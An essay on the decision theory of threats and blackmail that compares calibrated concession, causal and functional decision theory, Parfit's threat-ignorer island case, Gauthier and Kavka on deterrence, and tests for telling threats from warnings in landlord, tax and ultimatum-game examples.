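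Calibrated concession also changes what a threatener wants the target to believe. Ellsberg (1968) observed in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* that a threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would hurt the threatener, so a threatener who faces a CDT agent has reason to play down that harm. Against a target who uses the formula, he can also gain by exaggerating it. If the blackmailer in the example persuaded his target that publishing would cost him $1,000 instead of $10, she would pay him nearly half the time. So she should be sceptical of threateners who dwell on how much they would suffer.

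When threateners really differ in their costs and the target can see the difference, she can use a separate threshold for each. If she can't see it, she needs a single policy for all of them. Suppose that over the years 110 people could demand $1,000 from her by threatening to do $5,000 worth of harm. Carrying out the threat would cost 95 of them $1,000 and five of them $10. These 100 threaten only if they expect to profit. The other ten are stubborn and threaten her whatever she does. The last column shows the results if the harm is $1,000,000 instead of $5,000.

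| Target's policy | Who threatens | Total loss if the harm is $5,000 | Total loss if the harm is $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never pay | 10 stubborn | $50,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Pay just under 1% of the time | 10 stubborn | $49,600 | $9,900,000 |
| Pay just under 50% of the time | 10 stubborn, 5 with low costs | $45,000 | $7,500,000 |
| Always pay | All 110 | $110,000 | $110,000 |

To be unexploitable by everyone, the target has to set her policy by the threatener with the lowest cost, which means paying less than 1% of the time. But when the harm is $5,000, she does better to pay nearly half the time and let five people exploit her, because she then loses less to the ten stubborn ones. If there were only five stubborn people, she would lose $30,000 by paying nearly half the time, compared with $24,800 by paying less than 1% of the time. So the policy that minimizes a target's losses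 sometimes leaves some threats profitable.

### When the payoffs are unknown

Ellsberg thought that blackmail depended on such subjective estimates of payoffs that "the answer to successful blackmail is not within the scope of logic". Samin advises a target who knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs to refuse. If she knows something, she can concede with a probability low enough that she is certain it does not encourage the threat. In the formula, she should use the lowest cost and the highest gain that she cannot rule out. If the cost might be zero, she should never concede.

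This advice is sound for a target who wants to be unexploitable, but less convincing for one who would accept some exploitation to avoid a great harm. In the last column of the table, flat refusal costs $10,000,000 and always paying costs $110,000. With harm this large, she would do better to pay even if her reputation brought her thousands of demands for $1,000, because it would take 10,000 such payments to cost her as much as ten refusals.

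But threateners would soon demand more than $1,000. If they know that the target will pay anything to avoid losing $1,000,000, they can each ask for $500,000, and if all 110 did so, she would lose $55,000,000. A cautious target might therefore pay small demands and refuse larger ones. Threateners can still exploit this policy, but it limits how much each can take. It leaves her better off than refusing every demand if enough people would carry out their threats against a known refuser, and worse off if hardly anyone would. Even if she knows little about a particular threatener's payoffs, she may have a reasonable idea of which is more likely.

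Asked in the comments how someone could publicly follow a policy of randomising without being accused of gambling with people's lives, Samin suggested publishing statistics on past decisions. He also said that it may make sense never to give in to some kinds of threat. A commenter argued that a target does not need to randomise as long as the other side cannot predict her decision, and gave the example of a nuclear power that builds decoy silos so that an attacker cannot be sure of destroying all its missiles.

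### Blackmail in functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares use blackmail to show how functional decision theory (FDT) differs from rival theories. In their Mechanical Blackmail problem, which comes from earlier work by Soares and Benja Fallenstein, a blackmailer has information that incriminates both himself and the target. He has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the target pays him $1,000 within 24 hours. Once he starts the program, he cannot stop it himself. He can perfectly predict whether the target will pay, and he starts the program only if he predicts payment.

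CDT and EDT agents who receive the blackmail letter both pay, because the program is already running and $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees this and can safely blackmail either one. Both agents would gladly have paid beforehand to bind themselves to refuse. An FDT agent refuses, by the same reasoning she uses in Parfit's Hitchhiker, so a perfect predictor never blackmails her.

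If the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes, her answer depends on how often. Suppose he wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay 0.09% of the time. A refuser then loses $1,000,000 in nine cases out of 10,000, an average of $900, while someone who pays always gets blackmailed and loses $1,000. The FDT agent refuses, even when she is holding the letter and knows that he has made a mistake. If he is wrong more than 0.1% of the time, paying becomes the better policy and she pays. (The paper gives 0.011% as an error rate at which she would pay, but refusing would then cost her only $110 on average, so this is probably a slip for 0.11%.)

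FDT therefore does not always recommend refusing blackmail. One commenter on *A reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*, a post defending the theory, claimed that a trivial calculation shows winning agents do not give in to blackmail. With these stakes, the claim is true only if fewer than one in 1,000 of the people who would blackmail a payer would also blackmail a refuser. In the table of 110 threateners, the proportion was one in 11.

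The FDT agent in this problem chooses only between paying and refusing. Calibrated concession gives her a third option, and it works unusually well here because the blackmailer stands to lose $1,000,000 if she refuses and gain only $1,000 if she pays. Blackmailing her is therefore unprofitable if she pays less than 1,000,000/1,001,000 of the time, or just over 99.9%. If she pays 99.9% of the time, he expects to lose a dollar. A margin that thin would deter only a very well-informed blackmailer, but she can easily widen it by paying 99% of the time, which raises his expected loss to about $9,000. If he still blackmails her by mistake 0.09% of the time, her average loss is about $10, compared with $900 for always refusing and $1,000 for always paying.

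This result requires that the blackmailer cannot predict her random choice. If he could foresee the roll of her die, he would start the program only when she was going to pay, and a target who paid 99% of the time would be almost as exploitable as one who always paid. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar distinction in a problem where Death has already written down where he will find a man the next day. A truly random coin gives the man an even chance of escaping, but a pseudorandom procedure does not help him, because Death can predict its output. Against a predictor who can foresee everything the target will do, including the result of any randomising, flat refusal is the only safe policy.

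Another of their problems, XOR Blackmail, involves no real threat. A homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 worth of damage to her house. An honest predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000 and explaining that he sent it only because either the rumour is false and she will pay, or the rumour is true and she will not. An EDT agent pays, because learning that she had paid would be evidence that she has no termites. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because paying has no effect on the termites. The sender does no harm if she refuses, so she has nothing to gain by conceding even 1% of the time. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents the case as isolating what is wrong with EDT.

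### Schwarz's criticism

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz explains why he did not recommend the paper for publication after refereeing a version of it for a philosophy journal. In one of his examples, someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting what his victims will do, but not infallible. The victim is certain that nothing like this will happen again, so refusing would not deter future blackmail. Schwarz calls it insane not to pay. The victim has already been blackmailed and cannot change that, so Schwarz considers it irrelevant that a person who refuses would probably have avoided the blackmail.

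Schwarz concedes that this is not much of an objection, since neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. The two sides disagree about whether it can be rational to refuse once the threat has been made. But he also questions the claim that FDT agents do better. Among people facing a blackmailer, those who follow CDT do much better, because they pay and escape. FDT agents do better only if one also counts the people whom blackmailers leave alone. Schwarz accepts that counting them is reasonable, and that purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes in a world like ours by following FDT, but he does not accept that this makes their decisions rational.

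Calibrated concession makes the recommendation less extreme without removing the disagreement. Suppose that exposing the victim would cost the blackmailer $1,000 and that ruin is as bad for the victim as losing $1,000,000. The threshold is 1,000/1,001, so the victim pays the dollar about 99.9% of the time. His expected loss is about $1,000, a thousandth of his loss under flat refusal. Schwarz could still object that it is absurd to run a one-in-a-thousand risk of ruin to avoid paying a dollar. If exposure would cost the blackmailer only a cent, the victim could pay no more than about 1% of the time, which is nearly as strange a recommendation as the one Schwarz attacks.

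He makes a more technical objection to the way FDT evaluates a refusal. Most theories judge an act by what would happen if the agent performed it. An FDT agent who considers refusing the blackmailer imagines that he never approached her, so the act comes out well because of situations in which she never performs it. This is less of a problem if the agent chooses a policy, because she can have a policy of refusing blackmail whether or not anyone tries it. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer that version of the theory, but they left it out of most of the paper for simplicity.

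Schwarz also points out that there are other ways to deter blackmailers. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than submit, and anyone who knew this would leave her alone. To succeed in a world like ours, Schwarz would design a CDT agent who cares about what happens to others. Pride is a good substitute for flat refusal, but it does not easily lead an agent to concede with just the probability that makes the threat unprofitable. She always refuses if her pride outweighs the harm and always gives in if the harm outweighs her pride. If the two were exactly balanced, she would be willing to choose at random, but she would have no reason to prefer that probability.

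## A threat that is certain to be carried out: Parfit's island

A blackmailer who predicts perfectly never threatens an FDT agent, so the agent never faces the harm that refusing would bring. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a target who does face that harm, because the threatener briefly forgets what she is like.

In a case Parfit calls "My Slavery", two people share a desert island. Both always act in their own interest and are transparent, meaning they cannot deceive each other. One of them then turns himself into a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out his threats, even when this is worse for him. He has a bomb that could blow up the island, and he forces the other person to work for him by regularly threatening to set it off. Killing him would not help her, because the bomb explodes automatically unless he keeps dialling a secret number. The only limit on his demands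 is that her life must remain worth living, since otherwise she would have no reason to give in.

She can free herself by becoming a threat-ignorer, someone who always ignores threats, even when she knows that this will be worse for her. The threatener can see that she has changed. If he threatened her now, she would ignore him and he would blow them both up, so he stops. (He could have threatened in advance to disregard any such change, but he did not think of it.)

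In the sequel, "How I End My Slavery", both have bad luck. He briefly forgets that she has become a threat-ignorer and repeats his usual threat to get a coconut she has just picked. She knows that he will carry it out, but she refuses, and the bomb kills them both.

### Parfit's argument

Parfit uses the story to argue that a disposition can be worth acquiring even though it is irrational to act on it. His argument has four steps:

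1. It was rational for her to become a threat-ignorer, because she was almost certain to gain her freedom and the risk of a new threat was small.
2. Parfit assumes that she could not have done this without coming to believe that ignoring threats is always rational. It was therefore rational for her to acquire that belief too.
3. When she refuses to give up the coconut, she knows that refusing will be disastrous for her and will benefit nobody. Such an act is irrational.
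4. So the fact that it was rational to acquire a disposition, or a belief about what is rational, does not show that it is rational to act on it.

Parfit does not criticise her for refusing. He calls her "rationally irrational" because she acts on a belief she had good reason to acquire. He also thinks that if everyone were transparent, each person would probably do best as a trustworthy threat-ignorer.

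Parfit also argues for this conclusion without relying on the island. Suppose the self-interest theory, which says people should always act in their own interest, implies that they would do well to believe some other theory. If the self-interest theory is true, the other theory is false because it contradicts it. If the self-interest theory is false, its implications are no evidence for the other theory. This is a problem for a quick argument for LDT, which says that CDT agents would turn themselves into something like LDT agents if they could. That may be true, but it does not show that LDT is the correct account of rational choice.

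### Gauthier and Kavka on deterrence

The philosopher David Gauthier took the opposite view, that an act is rational if it results from a disposition that is in the agent's interest to have. This view implies that it is rational to keep a promise even when breaking it would be better for the agent, because people known to be trustworthy can enter agreements that others cannot. It also implies that it is rational to die over a coconut, which Gauthier at first accepted, as Parfit (2001) recounts in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*.

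Nuclear deterrence raises the same question about threateners. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagines a nation that can probably prevent a terrible attack only by intending to retaliate. It knows that retaliation would kill many millions of innocent civilians, set back the world's recovery, and perhaps produce enough fallout to destroy the human race. Kavka concludes that it can be right to form the intention even though carrying it out would be wrong. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, he adds that such "evil" intentions "may pave the road to heaven", because they can prevent serious offences without harming anyone.

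This conflicts with the principle that a conditional intention is wrong if carrying it out would be wrong, which *Nuclear Deterrence and Wrongful Intentions* (1989), a doctoral thesis, discusses at length. A rational and morally good leader also cannot sincerely intend to retaliate, because she knows that she would not do it. Kavka argues that she would have to corrupt herself before she could form that intention.

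The philosopher David Lewis largely agreed with Kavka, though in *Devil's Bargains* he stressed that not every case of deterrence is paradoxical, since an intention to retaliate may be wrong for ordinary reasons, such as being too risky. Gauthier disagreed with both. He argued that if forming the intention is rational, carrying it out must be too, because nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires.

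Parfit answers that the policy does not require those acts. Deterrence needs only the intention, and if it succeeds, nobody retaliates. In other cases the agent should expect to act on her disposition, but the harmful acts are unwelcome side effects of it. She can accept the policy despite these side effects and still think the acts themselves are irrational.

Gauthier later revised his view, saying that it is rational to act on a disposition only if the agent still has reason to believe that acquiring it has made her life go better. The fatal demand for the coconut removes that reason, so the islander may give in. Parfit responded with a version of the story in which being a threat-ignorer once saved her life and a rescue party has just landed. She will soon be free if she hands over the coconut. Acquiring the disposition has still made her life go better overall, so the revised view implies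 that she should refuse and die.

Gauthier could avoid this by requiring the disposition to be in her interest at the time she acts. But then he could no longer show that it is always rational to keep promises. Someone who has already received the benefits of an agreement and could secretly break it would be better off losing her trustworthiness just long enough to do so.

By the time of *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier had given up part of his defence of deterrence, having noticed that threats differ from promises. A farmer who promises to help with his neighbour's harvest in return for help with his own has to keep the promise only if the neighbour has helped him, and he still ends up better off than if he had never made it. A threatener has to carry out a threat only if it has failed, and doing so leaves him worse off than if he had never made it. So it is normally irrational to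 carry out a failed threat, considered on its own.

A general policy of making threats can still be rational. A firm that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts prices may lose money on one occasion and still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy. But Gauthier excludes what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would bring disaster on the threatener if they failed. The loss would then exceed everything the policy had gained. A rational agent would not carry out such a threat, and so cannot sincerely make it, even if it is very unlikely to fail and offers the best prospects in advance.

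Gauthier says that resisting threats may also be a rational policy, but he does not work out how this limit would apply to it. On the island, the target would compare death with the slavery she would have suffered if she had never become a threat-ignorer. If she has been free for only a day, she has gained much less than she is about to lose, so under this limit she should hand over the coconut. But she is transparent, so the threatener could see that she would give in, and he would have no reason to stop threatening her.

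### The reply from logical decision theory

Parfit evaluates the refusal after the threatener has made his demand, whereas an updateless LDT agent evaluates it as if she did not yet know whether he will ever forget. Parfit gives no payoffs, but suppose that a lifetime of slavery would be as bad for her as losing 100,000 coconuts, and death as bad as losing 1,000,000. She is certain to be a slave if her policy is to give in, but if it is to refuse, she stays free unless he forgets, in which case she dies. Refusing is therefore better as long as the chance that he forgets is below 10%.

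Parfit relies on a similar calculation when he says that it is rational to become a threat-ignorer. An LDT agent thinks this calculation also settles whether to hand over the coconut. She is choosing one policy for all the situations she might face, and learning that she is in the unlucky one gives her no reason to choose again.

This reply assumes that the threatener's behaviour on other days depends on what she would do on this one. On an ordinary day he predicts her response and makes no threat. On the fatal day he does not consider her response, so no decision of hers could have prevented the demand. Refusing makes sense only if she refuses now through the same reasoning that he predicts on other days. If that reasoning led her to give in now, he would have predicted that she would give in on those days too.

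In Parfit's story, that may not be so. If she can tell that the threatener has forgotten, she could have a policy of refusing every threat except one made in a genuine lapse of memory. He is transparent, so he cannot pretend to have forgotten. With this exception she would occasionally lose a coconut, but it could save her life, so an LDT agent who could recognise the lapse would give in, as Parfit recommends. She would have reason to refuse only if the exception encouraged more threats, for example because the threatener could take a drug that made him forget. Gauthier assumed something like this when he said that any qualification might make her disposition less valuable to her in advance.

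A distinction in the philosopher Allan Gibbard's *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (1992) shows how much depends on the kind of prediction involved. A sentence such as "If I refuse, he expects me to refuse" can be read as a statement about evidence or as a counterfactual. The first reading may be true, because if the speaker learns that she is going to refuse, she can conclude that he expects it. It does not follow that if she were to refuse, he would have expected it.

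Gibbard illustrates the difference with a man who has won prizes of $58 and $67 and must mark the correct total on a multiple-choice test to collect the money. Because he is good at arithmetic, he can be confident before adding the numbers that if he is going to mark $130, the total is $130. But marking $130 for that reason would be wishful thinking, since the total is $125 whatever he marks. In Chicken, a driver who thinks "If I go straight, the other driver will have expected it and will swerve" makes the same mistake, and if both drivers think this way, they will crash.

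An LDT agent can answer that the sum of two prizes is not a prediction of what anyone will do. A threatener who predicts her by working through her reasoning would have made a different prediction if she had reasoned to a different conclusion. But the players Gibbard discusses predict each other by working out what it is rational to do and assuming that the other will do it. A player who departed from the rational choice would surprise her opponent.

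Predictions based on a person's expression may not depend on her decision either. Anthony DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that an untrustworthy person's face probably gives her away because she is seriously considering a dishonest act. Once she knows this, doing it gives her no further evidence of how others see her. If the threatener reads the islander this way, her decision about the coconut does not affect what he sees.

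Parfit would still object even if the threatener worked through her reasoning in full detail. Once he has made the demand, she knows that refusing will kill her, and his predictions about her on other days don't change that. However, LDT does avoid one of Parfit's objections to Gauthier. In a version of the robbery case, the robber sees the father take the drug that makes him insane and knows at once that threats are useless. The father then beats his children and burns his manuscripts, which achieves nothing. On Gauthier's view these acts are rational because they result from a useful disposition. An LDT agent would have no reason to choose them, since the robber's behaviour does not depend on them. The islander's refusal is harder to dismiss as a side effect, because it is exactly what the threatener predicts on the days when he leaves her alone.

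### Refusing once in a million times

A threat-ignorer always refuses, so a single lapse by the threatener is fatal. Calibrated concession makes her death far less likely. Suppose the coconut is worth 1 to the threatener and he loses 1,000,000 if he blows up the island. By the general formula, she can give in with any probability below 1,000,000/1,000,001. Refusing once in a million times is just enough to make the demand unprofitable.

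The table uses the earlier figures for her losses and assumes the coconut is worth 1 to her as well. The last column gives her average result if there is a 1% chance that he forgets once and demands a coconut.

| Target's policy | He never forgets | He forgets once | 1% chance of forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always concede | −100,000 | −100,000 | −100,000 |
| Flat refusal | 0 | −1,000,000 | −10,000 |
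| Calibrated concession | 0 | −2 | −0.02 |

Under calibrated concession, a lapse means that she loses the coconut and faces a one-in-a-million chance of death, which is about as bad for her as losing a second coconut.

This works only if the threatener can distinguish someone who refuses once in a million times from someone who never refuses. Parfit assumes transparency, which makes this possible, but in ordinary life nobody could learn such a policy by watching it. The target could make the policy easier to notice by refusing once in a thousand times. On average, the threatener would then lose about 999 from each demand, and the target would lose about 1,001 from a lapse. That is still much better for the target than slavery or certain death.

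The risk accumulates if the threatener keeps making demands anyway. If she refuses once in a million times and he demands a coconut every day for 30 years, the bomb has about a 1.1% chance of going off. After 100,000 demands the chance is about 9.5%, and after a million it is about 63%. On average, he collects about a million coconuts before she refuses, and then loses something worth a million coconuts to him.

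He also gains nothing by splitting a large demand into small ones. Suppose he asks for a lifetime of labour, worth 100,000 to him, in a single demand. To make this unprofitable, she has to refuse slightly more than one time in 11, or about 9.1% of the time. He would run about the same total risk of refusal by making 100,000 separate demands for one coconut each. If she instead refused every demand once in a million times, whatever its size, he could exploit her by asking for everything at once.

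Calibrated concession does not answer Parfit's objection to the act of refusing. Suppose she decides by drawing a number from one to a million and draws the only number that means "refuse". She now knows that she will die if she refuses and lose a coconut if she gives in. The low odds of drawing that number give her no reason to refuse once she has drawn it.

Random choices are easier to justify in standard game theory. In a mixed equilibrium, such as the one in Chicken where each driver swerves about 95% of the time, a player randomises between acts that are equally good for her, given what the other is doing, so she loses nothing by following the coin. Gibbard finds even this strange, because any other mixture would be just as good for her. For the islander, giving in is far better than refusing once the threat has been made, so she can justify refusing only by appealing to the policy,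 as a threat-ignorer does.

### A CDT agent who can commit

She could avoid this choice by building a machine that draws the number itself and, if the draw goes against her, locks the coconut where neither of them can reach it. She would then never have to act against her own interest. Building the machine would be rational by anyone's standards, including Parfit's, so a CDT agent would build it too.

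DiGiovanni makes this point about LDT in general. A CDT agent who can commit herself will adopt a policy that is best to adopt in advance, even if it will sometimes require acts that make her worse off. The commitment removes her other options, so she does not violate CDT when she later carries out the policy. Parfit's islander is an example. She starts out purely self-interested, sees that she would be better off as a threat-ignorer, and becomes one.

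A defender of LDT might say that an LDT agent does not have to plan ahead, because she can work out the right response when the threat arrives. DiGiovanni replies that if she adopted LDT beforehand, she committed herself in advance, as the CDT agent did, and that if she adopts it only when she hears the threat, it is unclear why the threatener's earlier prediction should depend on her new way of deciding. Such dependence would require more than two people accepting the same decision theory, since they may still model the situation differently or rely on different evidence.

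An agent who follows LDT can still avoid the effort of making commitments. Parfit's self-interested islander has to change her beliefs about rationality, and Parfit suggests that people in a similar case would have to hire hypnotists and then forget having done so. Gauthier discusses the burden of binding oneself in connection with Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a wealthy donor will pay someone a million dollars at midnight if he believes that she intends to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin will make her ill for a day, and she keeps the money whether or not she drinks it. Kavka thinks that drinking the toxin would be irrational, which makes it hard for her to form the intention.

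Gauthier points out that the agent would gladly spend the night tied to a couch, with a tube in her mouth set to release the toxin at eight, if this would convince the donor. It would be better still to decide to drink the toxin and then drink it, without any discomfort from the couch. An LDT agent can do this if the donor's belief depends on what she will decide in the morning. The donor could see the couch, but without it he has to be able to tell that she is the kind of person who will drink the toxin, or she gains nothing. DiGiovanni considers it a big assumption that updateless agents can make their updatelessness credible.

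The two kinds of agent also respond differently to predictions made before they had a chance to commit, as in Mechanical Blackmail, where the program is already running when the letter arrives. By then a CDT agent sees no benefit in committing to refuse, while an LDT agent may still refuse. This is an advantage only if the blackmailer really did model her reasoning, and DiGiovanni thinks people have exaggerated how often that happens in real situations.

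## Boulders, landlords and messengers: when a demand is a threat

Parfit's islander knows who is threatening her and what he wants, but other targets may know neither and must first decide whether they are facing a threat. Samin argues in his post that a target should treat even a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other threatener, although nothing she does will change how the stone behaves. He reasons that a target who makes an exception for stones will have more of them thrown at her.

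A commenter objected that any driver would swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards her car, or a charging animal too stupid to model her reasoning. The post advises a target who knows nothing about the other side's payoffs to refuse. A driver knows nothing about a boulder's payoffs, so if she followed this advice literally, she would not swerve. But if drivers do swerve for boulders, other agents have a reason to make themselves look like boulders.

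Samin replied that by a stone he meant a player with fixed behaviour in a game whose payoffs are known. A boulder that came loose in the rain is not such a player. Swerving for it does not bring more boulders down the hill, so an LDT agent swerves. If someone rolled it to make drivers swerve, it is a threat and the usual rule applies. Samin later added that this holds even if the person was not thinking of LDT agents in particular and only expected some drivers to swerve.

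This addition fits badly with the rest of his answer. Suppose a gang rolls boulders because most drivers swerve, and would keep doing so whatever the few LDT agents on the road did. An LDT agent who swerves then attracts no extra boulders, so by Samin's own reasoning she should swerve. She has reason to refuse only if her policy affects the gang's plans, perhaps because many other drivers reason as she does.

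Two boulders of the same size and speed can therefore call for different responses because of how they came to be rolling. The driver has to infer this history, for instance from whether anyone nearby would profit if she swerved. Even the full history may not settle whether something is a threat. Nobody designed a bull to charge at walkers, but its ancestors may have kept more grass because intruders gave way to them. A walker who stood her ground would not change how bulls behave in her lifetime, so she should get out of the way.

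### The rock that demands $9

Not knowing the history costs the responder money. Suppose the proposer in the ultimatum game is a rock with "$9" painted on it. A responder who always accepts gets $1, and the rock's owner gets $9. Under calibrated concession, she accepts 55.2% of the time, so on average she gets 55 cents and the owner gets $4.97. Someone who made the rock to get more than half would have done better by asking for $5.

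Yudkowsky uses the same figure for a proposer who faces a robot programmed to reject any offer below $9. If someone designed the robot, the proposer should offer $9 at most 55% of the time. Otherwise, any agent able to rewrite itself would gain by becoming a simple program that rejects less than $9. The limit does not apply if the robot is a natural feature of the environment, just as a farmer should not reject a field's "offer" because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain.

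Now suppose the responder cannot tell natural rocks from manufactured ones. Over the years she meets 100 natural rocks that demand $9. A few people could also make such rocks, and will if they expect to get more than the $5 they would get by dealing fairly.

| Responder's policy | Her total with 5 potential makers | Her total with 50 potential makers |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every rock's demand | $105 | $150 |
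| Refuse every rock | $25 | $250 |
| Accept 55% of the time | $80 | $305 |
| Accept from natural rocks, and 55% of the time from others (if she can tell them apart) | $125 | $350 |

Natural rocks have the same effect here as stubborn threateners, since they appear whatever her policy is. She does better to accept every demand if there are 11 or fewer potential makers, and to use the rule if there are more. The ability to distinguish natural rocks from the others would be worth another $20 to her with five potential makers and $45 with 50. On an ordinary road, hardly anyone gains by rolling boulders and a collision is far worse than losing a dollar, so a driver should swerve without investigating.

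### No agent does best in every problem

*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* uses the same rock to argue that no agent does best in every problem. In the post's symmetrical version of the game, two players each name a whole number of dollars, at least one. If the numbers add up to $10 or less, each player gets the amount they named. Otherwise, both get nothing.

Take any agent, X, and consider what it does against a rock that always names $9.

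- If X always names $1, let the problem be to play this game against X. A second copy of X averages at most $5, because the two copies are in the same position and have at most $10 to share. The rock gets $9 in the same problem, so it does better than X.
- If X sometimes names more than $1, let the problem be to play against the $9 rock. X gets nothing whenever it asks for more, so it averages less than $1. A rock that always names $1 gets $1 every time.

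The post assumes that an LDT agent would name $1 against a natural rock, which is the first case. A commenter replied that calibrated concession already solves this problem, because the $9 rock would then average less than $5. But an agent who uses calibrated concession against this rock is in the second case, since she averages 55 cents while the $1 rock gets a dollar.

The post points out that a player cannot profit from this by becoming a rock or building one, because an LDT opponent would refuse them the $9, so "only a truly natural $9 rock can win". A commenter concluded that LDT does no worse in this game than any other agent a designer could have chosen, because a rock the designer built would average slightly less than $5. Another said that calling the rock more rational was like calling it rational to buy a lottery ticket because that ticket won. The comparison is not very good,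 because the buyer does not know which ticket will win, whereas the post assumes that the players know the game and their opponent.

Defenders of LDT answer more generally by limiting what they claim for it. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Fair problem class*, calls a class of problems fair if payoffs depend only on agents' choices and policies, not directly on the algorithm behind them. For example, a problem is unfair if it pays $10 only to agents who choose X because it comes first in the alphabet. In a forum comment, Yudkowsky imagines a judge called Alpha who rewards only agents that decide alphabetically. He accepts that alphabetical choice would be the most useful algorithm against Alpha, but still calls it irrational. On his account, LDT recommends itself only when payoffs depend on what an agent is disposed to choose.

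One commenter argued that a game against an LDT agent is unfair in this sense if the agent gives $9 to natural rocks but not to anyone who imitates them. The post's author answered that calling LDT the best theory for fair problems would then be misleading, because those problems could not include LDT agents as opponents.

Both have a point. If an agent treats every player who demands $9 alike, anyone can exploit it when it always gives in, and when it sometimes refuses, it loses money to natural rocks. It can avoid both outcomes only by considering where the demand came from, as Samin and Yudkowsky recommend, but then it is no longer a fair problem for the players who deal with it.

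The argument applies to CDT as much as to LDT, so it does not favour either. But it weakens a common argument for LDT, that the rational agent should end up better off. Schwarz calls it standard lore in decision theory that being irrational is sometimes an advantage. Yudkowsky says much the same about Alpha, so the two sides disagree about which problems count as tests of rationality. The post's author still thinks LDT is the best theory so far, and suggests that one option is to define rationality as following LDT.

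### Landlords, lenders and the state

The rule can also go wrong if a target applies it to ordinary demands. One commenter warned that people who try to ignore threats may also ignore "pay your mortgage or we'll repossess your house". A lender would repossess the house because it would rather have the house than an unpaid loan. Samin agreed, and said that LDT agents also pay their rent, because a landlord would otherwise evict them to get rent from someone else.

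A practical test is whether the act would serve the speaker even if the target could never comply. The legal scholar Einer Elhauge proposes nearly the same test to explain why courts sometimes condemn threats to do something lawful. He calls a threat contrived if the speaker would not have carried out the act had no threat been possible, and argues that only contrived threats are coercive. An uncontrived warning can only benefit the parties who reach an agreement, although the agreement may harm others. Elhauge thinks the test explains why the US government acted unconstitutionally when it threatened states with the loss of Medicaid funds, which pay for health care for people on low incomes.

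Suppose a flat rents for $1,000 a month and finding a new tenant takes a month. If the present tenant stops paying, the landlord gets $11,000 over the next year by evicting her and nothing by letting her stay. He would evict her even if she could never pay, so his demand for rent is a warning rather than a threat.

Now suppose she pays $1,000 a month and he demands $1,400. Evicting her would bring him $11,000 over the year, compared with $12,000 if he left the rent alone, so the demand is a threat. If she gave in, he would collect $16,800. By the general formula, she can agree with any probability below 1,000/5,800, or about 17%, without making the demand worthwhile for him. But if other people would pay $1,400, evicting her would bring him $15,400, and the same demand would be a warning.

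The test has to consider the speaker's interests as they stood before he began preparing his demand. Once the customer has signed the contract that makes dropping the matter more expensive than suing the shop owner, suing serves his interest, so his demand looks like a warning. But he would not have signed if the owner could never have paid him. Samin similarly says that someone who acts in his own interest is not making a threat, unless he or someone else shaped that interest to influence the target.

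White, a philosopher who compares theories of coercion, describes another approach, under which a threat is permissible if the threatened act is permissible. A coach who threatens to make her players run laps if they are late for practice does nothing objectionable. By Elhauge's test, this threat may well be contrived, since the coach might have no other reason to order the laps.

A player who wants to avoid exploitation can still comply, because the coach is asking for no more than is fair. The threshold in the general formula is then 100%, since the coach gains nothing from a concession compared with fair dealing. The player can turn up on time every day, just as a responder accepts every offer of $5. So if the target can judge whether a demand is fair, it matters less whether the demand is technically a threat.

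One commenter on Samin's post called taxes a mixture of a willing trade, a solution to a collective action problem and a threat. Samin agreed that taxes are somewhat like threats but doubted that they are unfair, since people want everyone to pay for good government. He added that anyone who thinks they are unfair can move somewhere with different taxes. Another commenter objected that this is difficult for Americans, because the United States taxes citizens who live abroad.

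Even if a tax is unfair, a lone taxpayer has little to gain by refusing at random. Suppose she owes $10,000 and prosecuting her would cost the government $30,000, but the example would keep $35,000 coming in from other people. The government gets $10,000 if she pays and a net $5,000 if she refuses. It gains either way, so no probability of refusal will deter it from making the demand. If most taxpayers refused together, prosecuting one of them would no longer keep the others paying, and the government would lose $30,000 on each case.

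Samin made a stronger claim about criminal punishment. He thinks it makes sense to jail people to stop them from committing more crimes, or to refuse to trade with them, but that punishment meant only to deter would not work on smarter agents. A commenter replied that a smart person today should take such threats seriously, because the state has reason to follow through to discourage others. The commenter also argued, without entirely trusting the inference, that if preventing crime is in people's interest, a smarter population should be able to make punishment work at least as well as it does now.

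Samin answered that a society of mostly smart people would overthrow a government that did something unfair. This may be right about unfair laws, but it does not address laws that everyone wants. Someone who obeys such a law gives the state no more than it would get under a fair arrangement, so calibrated concession allows her to obey it every time. Samin's claim about deterrence is too strong if it covers such laws.

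A threatener may likewise punish people who cannot respond, in order to influence those who can. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) discusses a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In this version, either player can also press a button marked "Nuke", which gives both −100. A threatener announces that he will defect, and that he will press the button unless the other player cooperates.

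The post quotes Yudkowsky's argument that nobody would make this threat to a rock that always defects, because the rock could not give in. A rational agent should therefore do at least as well as the rock, unless she meets someone who will accept a loss to punish particular ways of deciding. The post's author replies that he would nuke the occasional rock, so that his other victims would not expect to escape by becoming rocks.

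The test gives different answers depending on whether one applies it to a single act or to the threatener's whole policy. Nuking this rock serves him even though the rock can never comply, which makes his announcement look like a warning. But if none of his victims could comply, he would have no reason to nuke any of them, so his policy as a whole is a threat. A single victim is in much the same position as the lone taxpayer. Her refusal deters him only if he loses more by nuking her than he gains by making an example of her.

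### Messengers and disguises

An agent that wants to seem as unresponsive as a boulder can send someone else with the demand. One commenter described a messenger who delivers an offer but has no authority to discuss its terms. Customer service staff are often in this position, since their jobs may depend on sending complainants away with nothing and never passing a call to a manager. Schelling similarly observed that a firm that hires a professional debt collection agency puts itself out of reach of its debtors' pleas and threats.

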